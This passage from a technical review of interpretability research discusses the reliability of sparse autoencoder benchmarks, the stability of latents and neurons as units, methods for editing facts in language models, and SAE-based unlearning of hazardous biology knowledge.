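Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked how much the scores in SAEBench vary for reasons unrelated to the SAE. For RAVEL, this meant scoring one Gemma Scope SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B five times with different random seeds:

| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
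| Disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |

The Disentangle score varies very little between runs, although it is the average of Isolation and the much noisier Cause score. This is only possible if Isolation falls by nearly the same amount whenever Cause rises. That probably happens because each run trains a new mask, and some masks copy slightly more of the hidden state than others. Two researchers could therefore test the same SAE and report clearly different Cause scores but nearly the same Disentangle score.

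The 0.004 threshold accounts only for variation between repeated tests of the same SAE. Retraining an SAE can change its score far more. Korznikov and colleagues' ordinary BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.720, with a standard deviation of 0.049 across three seeds, so the softly frozen decoder's 0.728 is effectively the same score.

Chanin also trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 metrics, including Disentangle, distinguished the variants better than chance. The Cause score alone ranked a different variant first for each seed.

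A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin checked several other SAEBench metrics on synthetic data, where the true features are known, but couldn't check RAVEL this way because it requires intervening on a real language model. So there is no direct evidence that an SAE with a higher RAVEL score has recovered more of the model's features. This gap could matter, because two other SAEBench metrics that ablate latents gave SAEs lower scores as training went on when 500 latents were ablated.

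### Latents that depend on the random seed

Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs differing only in their random starting weights share only part of their latents. If latents were the model's own features, two SAEs trained on the same hidden states should find the same ones. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites this result in a broader discussion of when representations agree.

The overlap depends heavily on how many latents can be active at once. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs on up to a billion tokens and counted the latents that reappeared across seeds. About 64% of latents reappeared when 64 could be active, about 56% with 128, and almost none with 256.

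This is a problem for editing, because Karvonen and colleagues found that RAVEL scores tended to be higher when more than 400 latents were active. The settings that make edits work best may therefore produce latents that a second training run would not reproduce. An experimenter can still use a single training run to guess which latents are stable. Predictions based on six statistics from one run ranked a stable latent above an unstable one about 87% of the time.

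Two latents can fail to match even when they have learned the same feature. Suppose two softly frozen SAEs start from different random directions r₁ and r₂, and both learn the feature f. Their latents are 0.8 r₁ + 0.6 f and 0.8 r₂ + 0.6 f, and the cosine between them is about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A common threshold for calling two latents the same is 0.7, so a comparison across seeds would count these as different.

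*From Plato to Aristotle* predicts that different runs may still learn the same subspace in parts of the space where their individual latents differ. If so, a mask over several latents might make much the same edit with either SAE. An instruction such as "ablate latent 4,312" still wouldn't transfer to the other SAE, because the numbering is arbitrary and the closest latent might cover a different mix of cities.

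### The case for stable features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that SAEs vary because each one finds a different part of a fixed set of features. They assume that every representation is an exact sum of at most K directions from a dictionary of M, and that the inputs cover the possible combinations well enough. They then prove that only one dictionary of that size and sparsity describes the representations exactly, ignoring the order of its directions. They call these directions atoms. No dictionary can describe the representations exactly with fewer than K directions per input, and a smaller dictionary would need at least 2K for some inputs.

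An SAE usually has far fewer latents than there are atoms. Peng and colleagues prove that a well-trained SAE with m latents and suitable sparsity recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

Here pᵢ is the share of inputs in which atom i is active, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. Suppose an SAE has 1,000 latents, the shares of all atoms beyond the 1,000 most common add up to 0.05, and C is 1. The theorem then guarantees recovery only for atoms active in at least 5% of inputs. Simulations recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees, but the most common atoms still came first, and larger SAEs added rarer ones.

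This predicts that a small SAE's latents should persist in larger ones. To test this, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of decoder directions for the Gemini model and 69.4% for the Nemotron model had a match in every larger SAE. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of directions matched. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, at most 15% matched.

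In splitting and absorption, specific latents take over cases from a general one. The theory also makes the surprising prediction that the general latent will come back if the SAE is large enough. In an SAE with 512 latents, a general latent for inputs starting with "a" fired on 96% of those starting with "ab". With 2,048 latents, it fired on only 24%, and a separate "ab" latent covered most of the rest. In much larger SAEs, a general "a" latent reappeared. For datasets on cities and biological species, recovery was best at 65,000 or 131,000 latents, for both broad and narrow categories.

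When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest, the dip for "a" disappeared. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. Allowing too many may cause a different problem, since few latents were stable across seeds with 256 active.

These results make it more plausible that SAEs converge on something real, but they leave the question open for factual recall. Peng and colleagues varied the SAE's size and training data but not its seed, and they studied summaries of whole texts instead of the state at "Paris" in the middle of a prompt. Their threshold for a match is also loose for editing. Two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart, so pushing a state along one moves it about as far perpendicular to the other as along it. And since common features are the most likely to persist, rare facts are again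 the least likely to have a dependable latent.

### Neurons as a rival unit

Other researchers have gone back to the model's existing units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons (the hidden units of an MLP layer) are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and used the neurons to trace how a model reaches its output.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), of the AI company Anthropic, argue in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that neurons look more confusing than they are because researchers mostly study what makes them fire. Shone and Dunlap instead study what each neuron adds to the residual stream. For example, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The prompts have little in common,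 but the neuron adds "John" in both cases.

By this standard, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, and the model recalls it through several interpretable paths. They conclude that facts are spread across many neurons but are still readable.

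That makes neurons more promising for reading a fact than for editing it. To change who the model says wrote the fourth Gospel, someone would have to alter many neurons, some of which are also used for other facts. Switching off the "John" neuron would presumably also make the model less likely to name John the Ripper.

The accuracy of the readings depends on the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which uses gradients averaged over many token positions to translate a middle layer's state into concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt this average, and they offer an improved version of the lens.

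Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire make a stronger case for neurons. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the polysemantic neurons that led the field towards SAEs. Each neuron has two poles, the positive and negative sides of its activation, and in preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and notes that the share depends on how one counts weak activations and defines a single job.

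In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP units for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one dominant role. AI agents also wrote descriptions of neurons, and a second model using these was 95% accurate at telling passages that activated a neuron from random text.

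However, random text is an easy comparison. A description such as "French places" would pass this test without showing whether the neuron distinguishes Paris from Lyon. Chen and colleagues' low interpretability scores for neurons in Gemma-2 don't contradict these results. Many of their neurons were only weakly active, and Tigges and colleagues find that weak activations are less important and harder to describe.

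The sparsity result comes from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models with the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. So even if each neuron is easy to describe, tracing a fact through a larger model may mean reading many more of them.

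Neurons do avoid two weaknesses of SAEs, since using them leaves no reconstruction error and doesn't depend on the random seed of a second network. They also seem to work for steering. Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that selected neurons steered open-weight models about as well as trained methods did. But steering a model's general behaviour is easier and needs much less precision than changing Paris's country while keeping its language.

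Natural language autoencoders turn a hidden state into a written description and then rebuild the state from the text, so they don't use a fixed set of units. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break models down completely into interpretable parts, but Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more weight to work that could improve AI safety within about 18 months.

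## Can a new fact be written in through sparse latents?

Copying latents from Tokyo to Paris can give Paris only what the model already associates with Tokyo. Someone who wants to update a model usually has a single sentence, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", and wants the model to give the new answer from then on. Two recent methods make this kind of edit, SCAN through a transcoder and MicroEdit through an SAE. Both borrow a central step from older editing methods that use neither transcoders nor SAEs.

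### The recipe without an SAE

ROME and its successors first search for a vector that makes the model give the new answer, then change the weights of one or more MLPs so that the model produces that vector on its own.

For the Eiffel Tower, Meng and colleagues would run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and replace one MLP's output at the last token of the subject with a trial vector v. Gradient descent adjusts v, leaving the weights alone, until "Rome" becomes likely. They put random text before the prompt so that v works in varied contexts, and they penalise changes in how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower. The weight change then follows from a formula:

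ΔW = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here k is the vector of neuron activations inside the MLP for the subject, and C summarises the activation vectors that ordinary Wikipedia text produces. Multiplying ΔW by k gives v − Wk, so the MLP's new output for the Eiffel Tower is exactly v. For other subjects, the output changes in proportion to how much their activation vectors overlap with C⁻¹k.

This works even if nobody understands v. Gradient descent finds v, which need not resemble how the model represents buildings that really are in Rome.

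MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), extends ROME to many facts at once. It searches for a target hidden state instead of a target MLP output, and divides the required change among several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). ROME requires an exact match for its one new fact, whereas MEMIT minimises the total squared error over all the new facts. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this as the main difference between the two objectives. After 10,000 zsRE edits with MEMIT, GPT-J answered 96.7% of the edited questions and 89.7% of the rewordings correctly. When the same edits were made one after another with ROME, it answered 21.0% and 19.6% correctly.

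MEMIT also does damage when edits arrive one at a time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that MEMIT's score on neighbouring facts in GPT-J fell continuously as edits accumulated. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this by restricting the weight change. They collect the activation vectors for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, find the directions in which these vectors have almost no component, and build a matrix P that keeps only those directions. They use ΔW·P in place of ΔW. If every preserved vector were a multiple of (1, 0), P would keep only the second coordinate. A new fact with the vector (1, 1) could still be edited through its second coordinate, while the edit would have no effect on the preserved vectors. In a real model, the preserved vectors have some component in every direction, so Fang and colleagues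 keep the directions where it falls below a small threshold, which makes the protection approximate.

After 2,000 sequential edits to Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% for reliability, 94.2% for generalisation and 67.9% for locality on CounterFact. MEMIT scored 65.7%, 64.7% and 51.6%. These scores only compare the probabilities of the old and new answers, so a model that had lost all its knowledge might still score about 50%.

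Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same scores after 2,000 edits. After 5,000, all three scores for Llama-3-8B were between 49% and 50%. GPT-J also fell to about 50% but was back at 97.8% reliability after 10,000 edits, which they could not explain. Even after 2,000 edits, the models wrote incoherent text, and Suresh and Hariharan couldn't tell whether the editing or a fault in the public code caused this.

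AlphaEdit also failed on Gemma2-2B, with a reliability of 45.3% on CounterFact and 0.4% on zsRE. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the cause is a normalisation step after each MLP in Gemma 2. This step rescales the MLP's output, whereas AlphaEdit relies on the weight change adding directly to the residual stream. The failure is relevant to SCAN because its comparison with AlphaEdit includes Gemma2-2B.

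### How SCAN makes an edit

SCAN, the method from Liu and colleagues, adds a vector to the hidden state whenever a prompt seems to concern an edited fact, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It uses public transcoders for every layer to determine where and when to add the vector.

To edit the Eiffel Tower's location, SCAN first runs the original prompt and records every transcoder latent that fires, at every layer and token. These latents become the nodes of a graph, along with the token embeddings, the transcoders' reconstruction errors and the output score for the old answer, "Paris". SCAN then estimates how much each node affects each later one. From latent u to latent v in a later layer, the estimate is

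a(u→v) = z_u × (e_v · J d_u)

where z_u is the activation of u, d_u is its decoder direction and e_v holds the encoder weights of v. The matrix J describes how a small change after the earlier MLP carries through to the input of the later one. The estimate is large when u fires strongly and adds something to the residual stream that v responds to.

A latent can also act through others. If u affects w by 0.5 and w affects v by 0.4, that path contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Writing A for the matrix of direct effects, SCAN adds up the paths of every length:

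B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

SCAN then prunes the graph by keeping each node's largest incoming influences until they account for a set share of the total. From the remaining latents, it selects those that fire on the last token of the subject. The listed settings are 200 latents for Gemma2-2B, 300 for Qwen3-8B and 450 for Llama3.1-8B.

Next comes the step that resembles ROME. SCAN trains new decoder vectors for the selected latents, by 50 steps of gradient descent, to raise the probability of "Rome". It adds only the difference between the new and old vectors to the model:

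Δh = Σ z_u (d′_u − d_u)

where d′_u is the trained version of d_u. It stores the trained vectors along with the list of selected latents.

SCAN also builds a graph for each new prompt and compares the prompt's selected latents with the stored list using Jaccard similarity, the number of latents on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the similarity exceeds 0.25, SCAN adds the stored edit. Two lists of 200 latents would have to share more than 80, since 80 / 320 = 0.25.

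Liu and colleagues made 1,000 edits in sequence and compared SCAN with six other methods. These are the CounterFact scores for reliability, generalisation and locality, in that order:

| Method | Gemma2-2B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 5 / 3 / 4 | 9 / 5 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 1 |
| AlphaEdit | 55 / 18 / 33 | 92 / 26 / 75 | 98 / 40 / 46 |
| MELO | 70 / 42 / 46 | 88 / 32 / 65 | 90 / 60 / 48 |
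| GRACE | 100 / 0 / 100 | 100 / 1 / 100 | 100 / 1 / 100 |
| SCAN | 100 / 89 / 92 | 100 / 98 / 93 | 100 / 87 / 95 |

GRACE and MELO also leave the original weights unchanged. GRACE stores replacements for hidden states, while MELO stores small sets of extra weights. Both apply an edit when the current state is close enough to a stored one. On zsRE and on WikiFactDiff, a dataset of facts that changed between 2021 and 2023, SCAN again had perfect reliability, with generalisation between 87% and 98% and locality between 89% and 100%.

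AlphaEdit's generalisation on Llama is 40% in this table, against 94% in Fang and colleagues' test of a slightly older Llama model. Much of the gap probably comes from the scoring. Liu and colleagues count an edit only if the new answer is the model's top prediction, which is harder than making it more likely than the old answer. The Gemma column may exaggerate SCAN's lead, because AlphaEdit does poorly on that architecture. But the two studies report very different reliability for AlphaEdit on zsRE with Gemma2-2B, 73.9% in one and 0.4% in the other.

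Liu and colleagues continued to 3,000 edits, but they report only general benchmarks for these, including MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. SCAN's scores held steady, while those of MEMIT and of RECT, another weight editor, fell towards zero after 2,000 edits. SCAN has an advantage here by design, because the original model answers any question that doesn't match a stored edit, however many edits there are. The result shows that stored edits rarely interfere with unrelated text, but not whether the edits themselves still work after 3,000.

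### Where SCAN's new answer comes from

The formula for Δh subtracts the original decoder direction d_u, so SCAN adds only the change made by training, not what the latent originally represented. These scores therefore don't show that SCAN found the latents for "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and rewrote them to mean "Rome".

That change can point in any direction. Suppose only one selected latent is active in a layer, its activation is 2, and adding the vector δ would make the model answer "Rome". Training can change the latent's decoder vector by δ/2, and SCAN will then add exactly δ. This works whether the latent represents capital cities or punctuation. With 200 latents in Gemma2-2B, whose hidden states have 2,304 coordinates, SCAN can adjust up to 460,800 numbers for a single fact. As in ROME, the edit is a vector found by gradient descent, and nobody has interpreted it. In contrast,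 when Deng and colleagues replaced a China component with a Nigeria component, the new answer had to come from what the latents already represented.

The latents determine where to edit, although ROME also edits at the last token of the subject. They also determine when to apply the edit, which clearly helps SCAN. GRACE has the same perfect reliability, but its edits almost never carry over to reworded prompts.

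Liu and colleagues tested which latents work best for recognising a prompt. They give the example of "The mother tongue of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes is" and "Arend Lijphart is a native speaker of". The answer to both is "Dutch", and both activate the same two latents in layers 19 and 24, which promote the names of languages. Editing these would affect questions about anyone's language. Such latents also make a poor trigger, as the average similarities for 1,000 CounterFact edits to Gemma2-2B show:

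| Latents compared | Similarity to a rewording | Similarity to an unrelated prompt | Rewordings recognised | Unrelated prompts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the pruned graph | 0.25 | 0.30 | 41% | 40% |
| Only those on the subject's last token | 0.51 | 0.15 | 94% | 92% |

Comparing all the latents makes an edited prompt look more like an unrelated prompt than a rewording of itself. When the comparison uses only the latents on the subject's last token, the trigger correctly decides whether to apply an edit more than 90% of the time. This is close to SCAN's final scores on the same model, which are 89% for generalisation and 92% for locality. On Qwen3-8B, the trigger recognises 99% of rewordings and rejects 93% of unrelated prompts, even closer to the final scores of 98% and 93%. Nearly all of SCAN's errors could therefore come from applying an edit to the wrong prompt or failing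 to apply it to the right one.

A much simpler trigger, which searches the prompt for the subject's name, might do as well on this test. CounterFact's rewordings are about the same subject as the edit and its unrelated prompts are about other subjects, so the search should separate them almost perfectly. Liu and colleagues don't report this baseline.

CounterFact's locality prompts also don't test other questions about the same subject. SCAN might select different latents for a question about Stieltjes's birthplace, because the pruned graph depends on the question, but it would choose them from the same latents active at the end of the name. If the trigger fires, SCAN will add a vector trained to produce the name of a language. Liu and colleagues list "Thomas Joannes Stieltjes was born in" as a rewording of the prompt about Stieltjes's mother tongue, so they may want the edit to apply there,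 although that would count as damage under RAVEL.

### MicroEdit

*MicroEdit* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary SAE on the residual stream at a single layer, instead of transcoders. For Llama-3-8B, it uses a public TopK SAE at layer 30 with about 131,000 latents, of which 192 can be active at a time.

An edit starts with the hidden states for a question such as "What university did Watts Humphrey attend?". The SAE's encoder, which stays fixed, picks the 192 most active latents for each token. Gradient descent then changes only the decoder vectors of those latents, so that the model gives the new answer when it continues from the SAE's reconstruction ĥ instead of the original state h.

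MicroEdit also needs a way to leave other questions alone, and it uses the reconstruction error for this. It computes

D = (average over tokens of ‖ĥ − h‖²) / 600

for each prompt. If D is at most 0.55, the model continues from ĥ, and otherwise it keeps h. Training makes this work by pushing D down for edited prompts. It first improves the reconstruction alone, then the reconstruction and the new answer together. A prompt that the SAE rebuilds unusually well is therefore probably one that MicroEdit has edited.

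Wang and colleagues tested the method on zsRE, adding edits one at a time. The closest competitor on most counts was WISE, which keeps its edits in an added memory. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| Edits so far | MicroEdit: reliability | MicroEdit: generalisation | MicroEdit: locality | WISE: reliability | WISE: generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 92% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
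| 10 | 93% | 78% | 95% | 86% | 80% |
| 100 | 89% | 71% | 97% | 71% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 65% | 100% | 61% | 57% |
| 3,000 | 83% | 59% | 100% | 47% | 44% |
| 5,000 | 80% | 54% | 100% | 42% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 72% | 47% | 100% | – | – |

ROME and MEMIT scored 2% or less after 1,000 edits. On Mistral-7B, MicroEdit's reliability after 1,000 edits was 80% and its generalisation 68%. MicroEdit was also tested on 600 passages in which GPT-3 had made factual errors. Training on the corrected sentences lowered Llama's perplexity on them from 15.8 to 2.3, where a lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. WISE lowered it to 3.7.

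The generalisation scores look less impressive next to the unedited model's 27%. After 10,000 edits, MicroEdit was only 20 points higher. GRACE scored 27% to 28% for most numbers of edits, so it gained little or nothing on rewordings.

MicroEdit's performance probably declines as edits accumulate because all its edits share one decoder. If a later fact activates some of the same latents as an earlier one, training on the later fact changes what the SAE adds for the earlier one. SCAN seems to avoid this by storing a separate set of trained vectors for each edit, which would explain its perfect reliability after 1,000 edits, but the storage it needs grows with every fact.

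MicroEdit is in the same position as SCAN regarding the content of the edits. Training moves the active decoder vectors, so the small subspace they span can come to include any direction that helps produce the new answer. This weakens Wang and colleagues' argument that the method keeps each change within that subspace. The latents have even less influence on where the edit is made than in SCAN. MicroEdit takes the latents that fire most strongly, without checking whether they affect the answer, and the experimenters chose the layer by trying several.

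Layer 30 is also very late, since Llama-3-8B has only 32 layers. By then, the model has presumably already retrieved its old answer. An edit there may change the output without changing the earlier recall. If so, it would probably not help with questions that need the fact as an intermediate step. Wang and colleagues found that late layers worked best, but zsRE tests only the edited question, a rewording and an unrelated question, so it would not reveal this problem.

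Their ablations help to show which parts of the method matter:

| Version, after 1,000 edits | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 87% | 65% | 100% |
| Without the TopK limit | 27% | 27% | 100% |
| Without the switch between ĥ and h | 85% | 64% | 67% |
| Without the first training stage | 50% | 43% | 100% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that sparsity is essential because performance falls to 27% without the TopK limit. But the unedited model also scores 27%, and a locality of 100% means that nothing else changed either. The simplest explanation is that the switch rejected nearly every prompt, edited or not, so the model almost never used its edits. They mention that D is hard to control without sparsity. To test whether sparse edits are better in themselves, they would have had to remove the switch along with the TopK limit, or retune the switch.

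The switch matters most for locality. Without it, every prompt passes through the edited SAE, and a third of the answers to unrelated questions are wrong. Ordinary reconstruction error may cause some of these wrong answers, but the ablations don't test this by running the unedited SAE.

### Choosing layers and filtering edits

Instead of training new decoder vectors, one could fine-tune the model in the ordinary way, then use the SAE to filter the resulting edit, keeping only the part that lies along directions the SAE has already learned for the relevant latents. Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) tried this with Gemma-3-4B-IT in *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection*. They targeted mathematical skill rather than a fact, so the results bear only indirectly on factual editing.

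They fine-tuned the model on 3,865 problems in number theory and subtracted the original weights from the new ones. The result is called a task vector. To find the layers where it belongs, they calculated for each latent

specificity = average activation on number theory / average activation on other subjects

and gave each layer the score of its most specific latent. Fourteen of the 34 layers scored at least 4. They then compared several ways of adding the task vector to the original model:

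| Method | Number theory problems solved | Subjects significantly improved |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.6% | – |
| Full task vector, all 34 layers | 30.0% | 0 of 7 |
| Filtered task vector, 14 selected layers | 33.9% | 0 of 7 |
| Full task vector, 14 selected layers | 39.4% | 5 of 7 |

Lei and colleagues conclude that SAEs are useful for deciding where to edit a model but not for filtering the edit itself. Filtering the task vector through an SAE kept only about 2% of its size, or 3.5% with an SAE sixteen times larger. They attribute this loss to a mismatch, since the SAE's decoder directions describe the model's activations, whereas a task vector describes a change in its weights.

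The filtered edit may also have failed because it was too small. It was about 2% of the original size, but the best filtered version had a scaling factor of only 0.70, close to the 0.80 used for the full task vector. It would have needed a factor of roughly 40 to be as large as the scaled task vector. Scaling it up might not have helped, but without that test we can't tell whether the filter kept the wrong part of the edit or too little of it.

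The evidence for using the SAE to choose layers is stronger but also has gaps. Raising the specificity threshold from 4 to 4.5 left 11 layers selected and removed every significant gain. A hand-picked block of middle layers still improved results on three subjects. The SAE's selection did better than that block, but Lei and colleagues don't compare it with random sets of 14 layers.

### Sparse edits without an SAE

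Sparsity can help an editor even when there is no SAE. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, return to MEMIT and change only its first stage, the search for a target. Let r be the difference between the target output and the MLP's current output, so that r is what the edit has to add. Their method, Sparse Target Optimization, adds a penalty to the search:

λ × (sum of the absolute values of the entries of r)

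This encourages the search to leave most coordinates nearly unchanged and to make the edit with a few large ones. The reason lies in how two edits interact. For facts a and b, the overlap between the two weight changes is

⟨ΔW_a, ΔW_b⟩ = (r_a · r_b)(q_a · q_b)

where q_a and q_b depend only on the MLP's activations for the two subjects. If r_a = (3, 0.5, 0.5) and r_b = (0.5, 3, 0.5), the first factor is 3.25. Setting the small entries to zero gives (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0), and the overlap disappears.

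In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the penalty cut the average size of r_a · r_b from 541 to 251 and hardly affected how well the targets produced the new answers. Part of that drop could come from r getting shorter, but the largest entries kept their size on average. Chen and colleagues also report that strengthening MEMIT's existing penalty on the length of r made the edits worse.

They made 2,000 CounterFact edits in a single batch and scored what the model actually wrote:

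| Model and method | Reliability | Generalisation | Unrelated prompts with the same top prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 75.0% | 43.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT with the penalty | 87.6% | 46.3% | 67.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 86.8% | 45.8% | 60.5% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit with the penalty | 99.2% | 52.9% | 75.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT | 92.3% | 70.4% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT with the penalty | 99.9% | 71.7% | 70.0% |

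Rewordings improved much less than reliability and locality did, as one would expect if the penalty mainly stops edits from interfering with each other.

The penalty applies to the raw coordinates of the MLP's output, and there is no particular reason to think each coordinate stands for a concept. So an edit can benefit from being sparse even if people can't interpret the units it uses. The same could be true of MicroEdit, because sparse latents make it less likely that two facts will change the same decoder vectors, whatever the latents represent. Two prompts that each activated a random 192 of 131,000 latents would share fewer than one on average, although real prompts share more.

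An SAE with a frozen random encoder, like the ones Korznikov and colleagues trained, could test this. If MicroEdit worked as well with random latents, sparsity alone would explain its success. If learned latents did better, that would suggest what they represent matters too. Wang and colleagues don't report this comparison, and Chen and colleagues don't include SCAN or MicroEdit among their baselines.

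## Can latents remove a fact, or only stop the model from saying it?

SCAN and MicroEdit give a model a new answer. Sometimes people want it to have no answer, perhaps because the fact is someone's phone number or would help build a weapon. Researchers call this unlearning. The term can mean suppression, where the model stops giving the answer but the information stays in its weights, or removal, where the information is gone.

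An experimenter can show that an edit suppresses a fact by asking for it in many wordings and checking that the answer never appears. Removal is harder to show, because a search may miss a fact that is still there. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal result as a model indistinguishable from one trained without the unwanted text. Such a model would have to guess on questions about the text, whatever their format, and would need as much training to learn those facts as to learn any other new ones. Retraining a large model for this comparison costs too much, so most studies show only that the model has stopped giving the answers.

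### Clamping latents on a biology test

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, made an early attempt at unlearning with two small Gemma chat models, gemma-2b-it and gemma-2-2b-it. They used the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. gemma-2b-it answered 44% of the 1,273 questions correctly. Because guessing among four options would give 25%, they kept only the 172 questions that the model got right in all 24 orders of the options.

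Their first experiment used a single latent from layer 9 of gemma-2b-it that fires on text about evolution and natural selection, and one question on the same topic. Setting the latent to zero made no noticeable difference, and the model still gave the right option a probability above 0.99. Clamping it to −5 also had little effect. The right option's probability began to fall at around −10, and by −20 the model gave a wrong option a probability above 0.99. Scores on unrelated subjects did not drop, even at −30.

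If the latent's activation is 5, zeroing it moves the hidden state by 5 along the decoder direction, while clamping it to −20 moves the state by 25. Zeroing presumably fails because other latents, the reconstruction error and other layers still carry the information the model needs to answer. The negative clamp works by adding a large vector, which can block an answer without erasing the information behind it. If the model had lost the information, it would probably have spread its probability over the four options, but it became almost certain of a wrong one. Farrell and colleagues ask whether such edits destroy knowledge or replace it with wrong information, but they don't settle the question.

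To test whether the direction of the push matters, they also used the same latents to detect the topic but pushed the hidden state along the directions of randomly chosen latents. This worked much less well in gemma-2-2b-it, but just as well in gemma-2b-it. The original latents in gemma-2b-it may therefore have only detected the topic, and any large push would have spoiled the answer.

To cover more questions, Farrell and colleagues clamped 10, 20 or 50 latents at once at layer 3 of gemma-2-2b-it, using a Gemma Scope SAE. They compared this with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which fine-tunes a model to produce scrambled hidden states on unwanted text and normal ones on other text. Clamping could lower the biology score as far as RMU did, but it did more damage than RMU to answers about history, geography, computer science and ageing, and less to the model's predictions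 of ordinary web text. They concluded that SAEs or the methods for intervening on them would have to improve to match fine-tuning. They also noted that clamping changes only activations, so the knowledge is still in the weights.

### Clamping only when the topic comes up

A latent for biology also fires on harmless text, so clamping it wherever it fires causes side effects. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) tried to clamp less often, at layer 7 of the base model Gemma-2-2B. Their Clamp Prime method sets each of five latents to −300, but only where its activation exceeds a small threshold. Their Refusal Clamp method monitors ten latents and, when any exceeds 0.05, sets a different latent to −500. Neuronpedia's description links that latent to refusing requests.

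They combine forgetting and retention in one score:

alignment = R_good × (1 − R_bad)

R is the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that remains after a method is applied, for harmless questions (R_good) and hazardous ones (R_bad). Refusal Clamp (0.82), RMU (0.81) and Clamp Prime (0.80) scored nearly the same. Refusal Clamp caused the largest drop in accuracy on hazardous questions, but also the largest drop on harmless ones.

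Refusal Clamp is very unlikely to remove the model's knowledge of biology, because the latent it changes isn't about biology. The method detects the topic and then disrupts the model. When Khoriaty and colleagues tried to extract answers with adversarial prompts, both the RMU model and the Refusal Clamp model produced gibberish, whereas a model that had never learned the subject would still write sentences. They add that clamping suits only models with closed weights, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the clamp.

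Dynamic SAE Guardrails, the method from Muhamed and colleagues, makes one decision for the whole prompt. It computes

ρ = (tokens on which a selected latent fires) / (all tokens in the prompt)

and clamps the selected latents on every token if ρ exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, it leaves the model alone. If the latents fire on 12 of a prompt's 40 tokens, ρ is 0.3. Muhamed and colleagues usually set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary Wikipedia texts fall below it.

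Muhamed and colleagues tested this on gemma-2-2b-it, again using only questions the model had answered correctly in every order. They compared methods at settings that kept at least 99% of the model's answers on unrelated subjects. Accuracy on the biology questions fell to 29.6% with the guardrail, 50.0% with RMU and 59.2% with the clamps of Farrell and colleagues. The guardrail also beat both when they chose its latents just by searching Neuronpedia's descriptions for "Biology". Deng and colleagues had found that a search for "Spain" would miss the latents that mattered, but recognising a whole subject is easier than finding the latents for one country.

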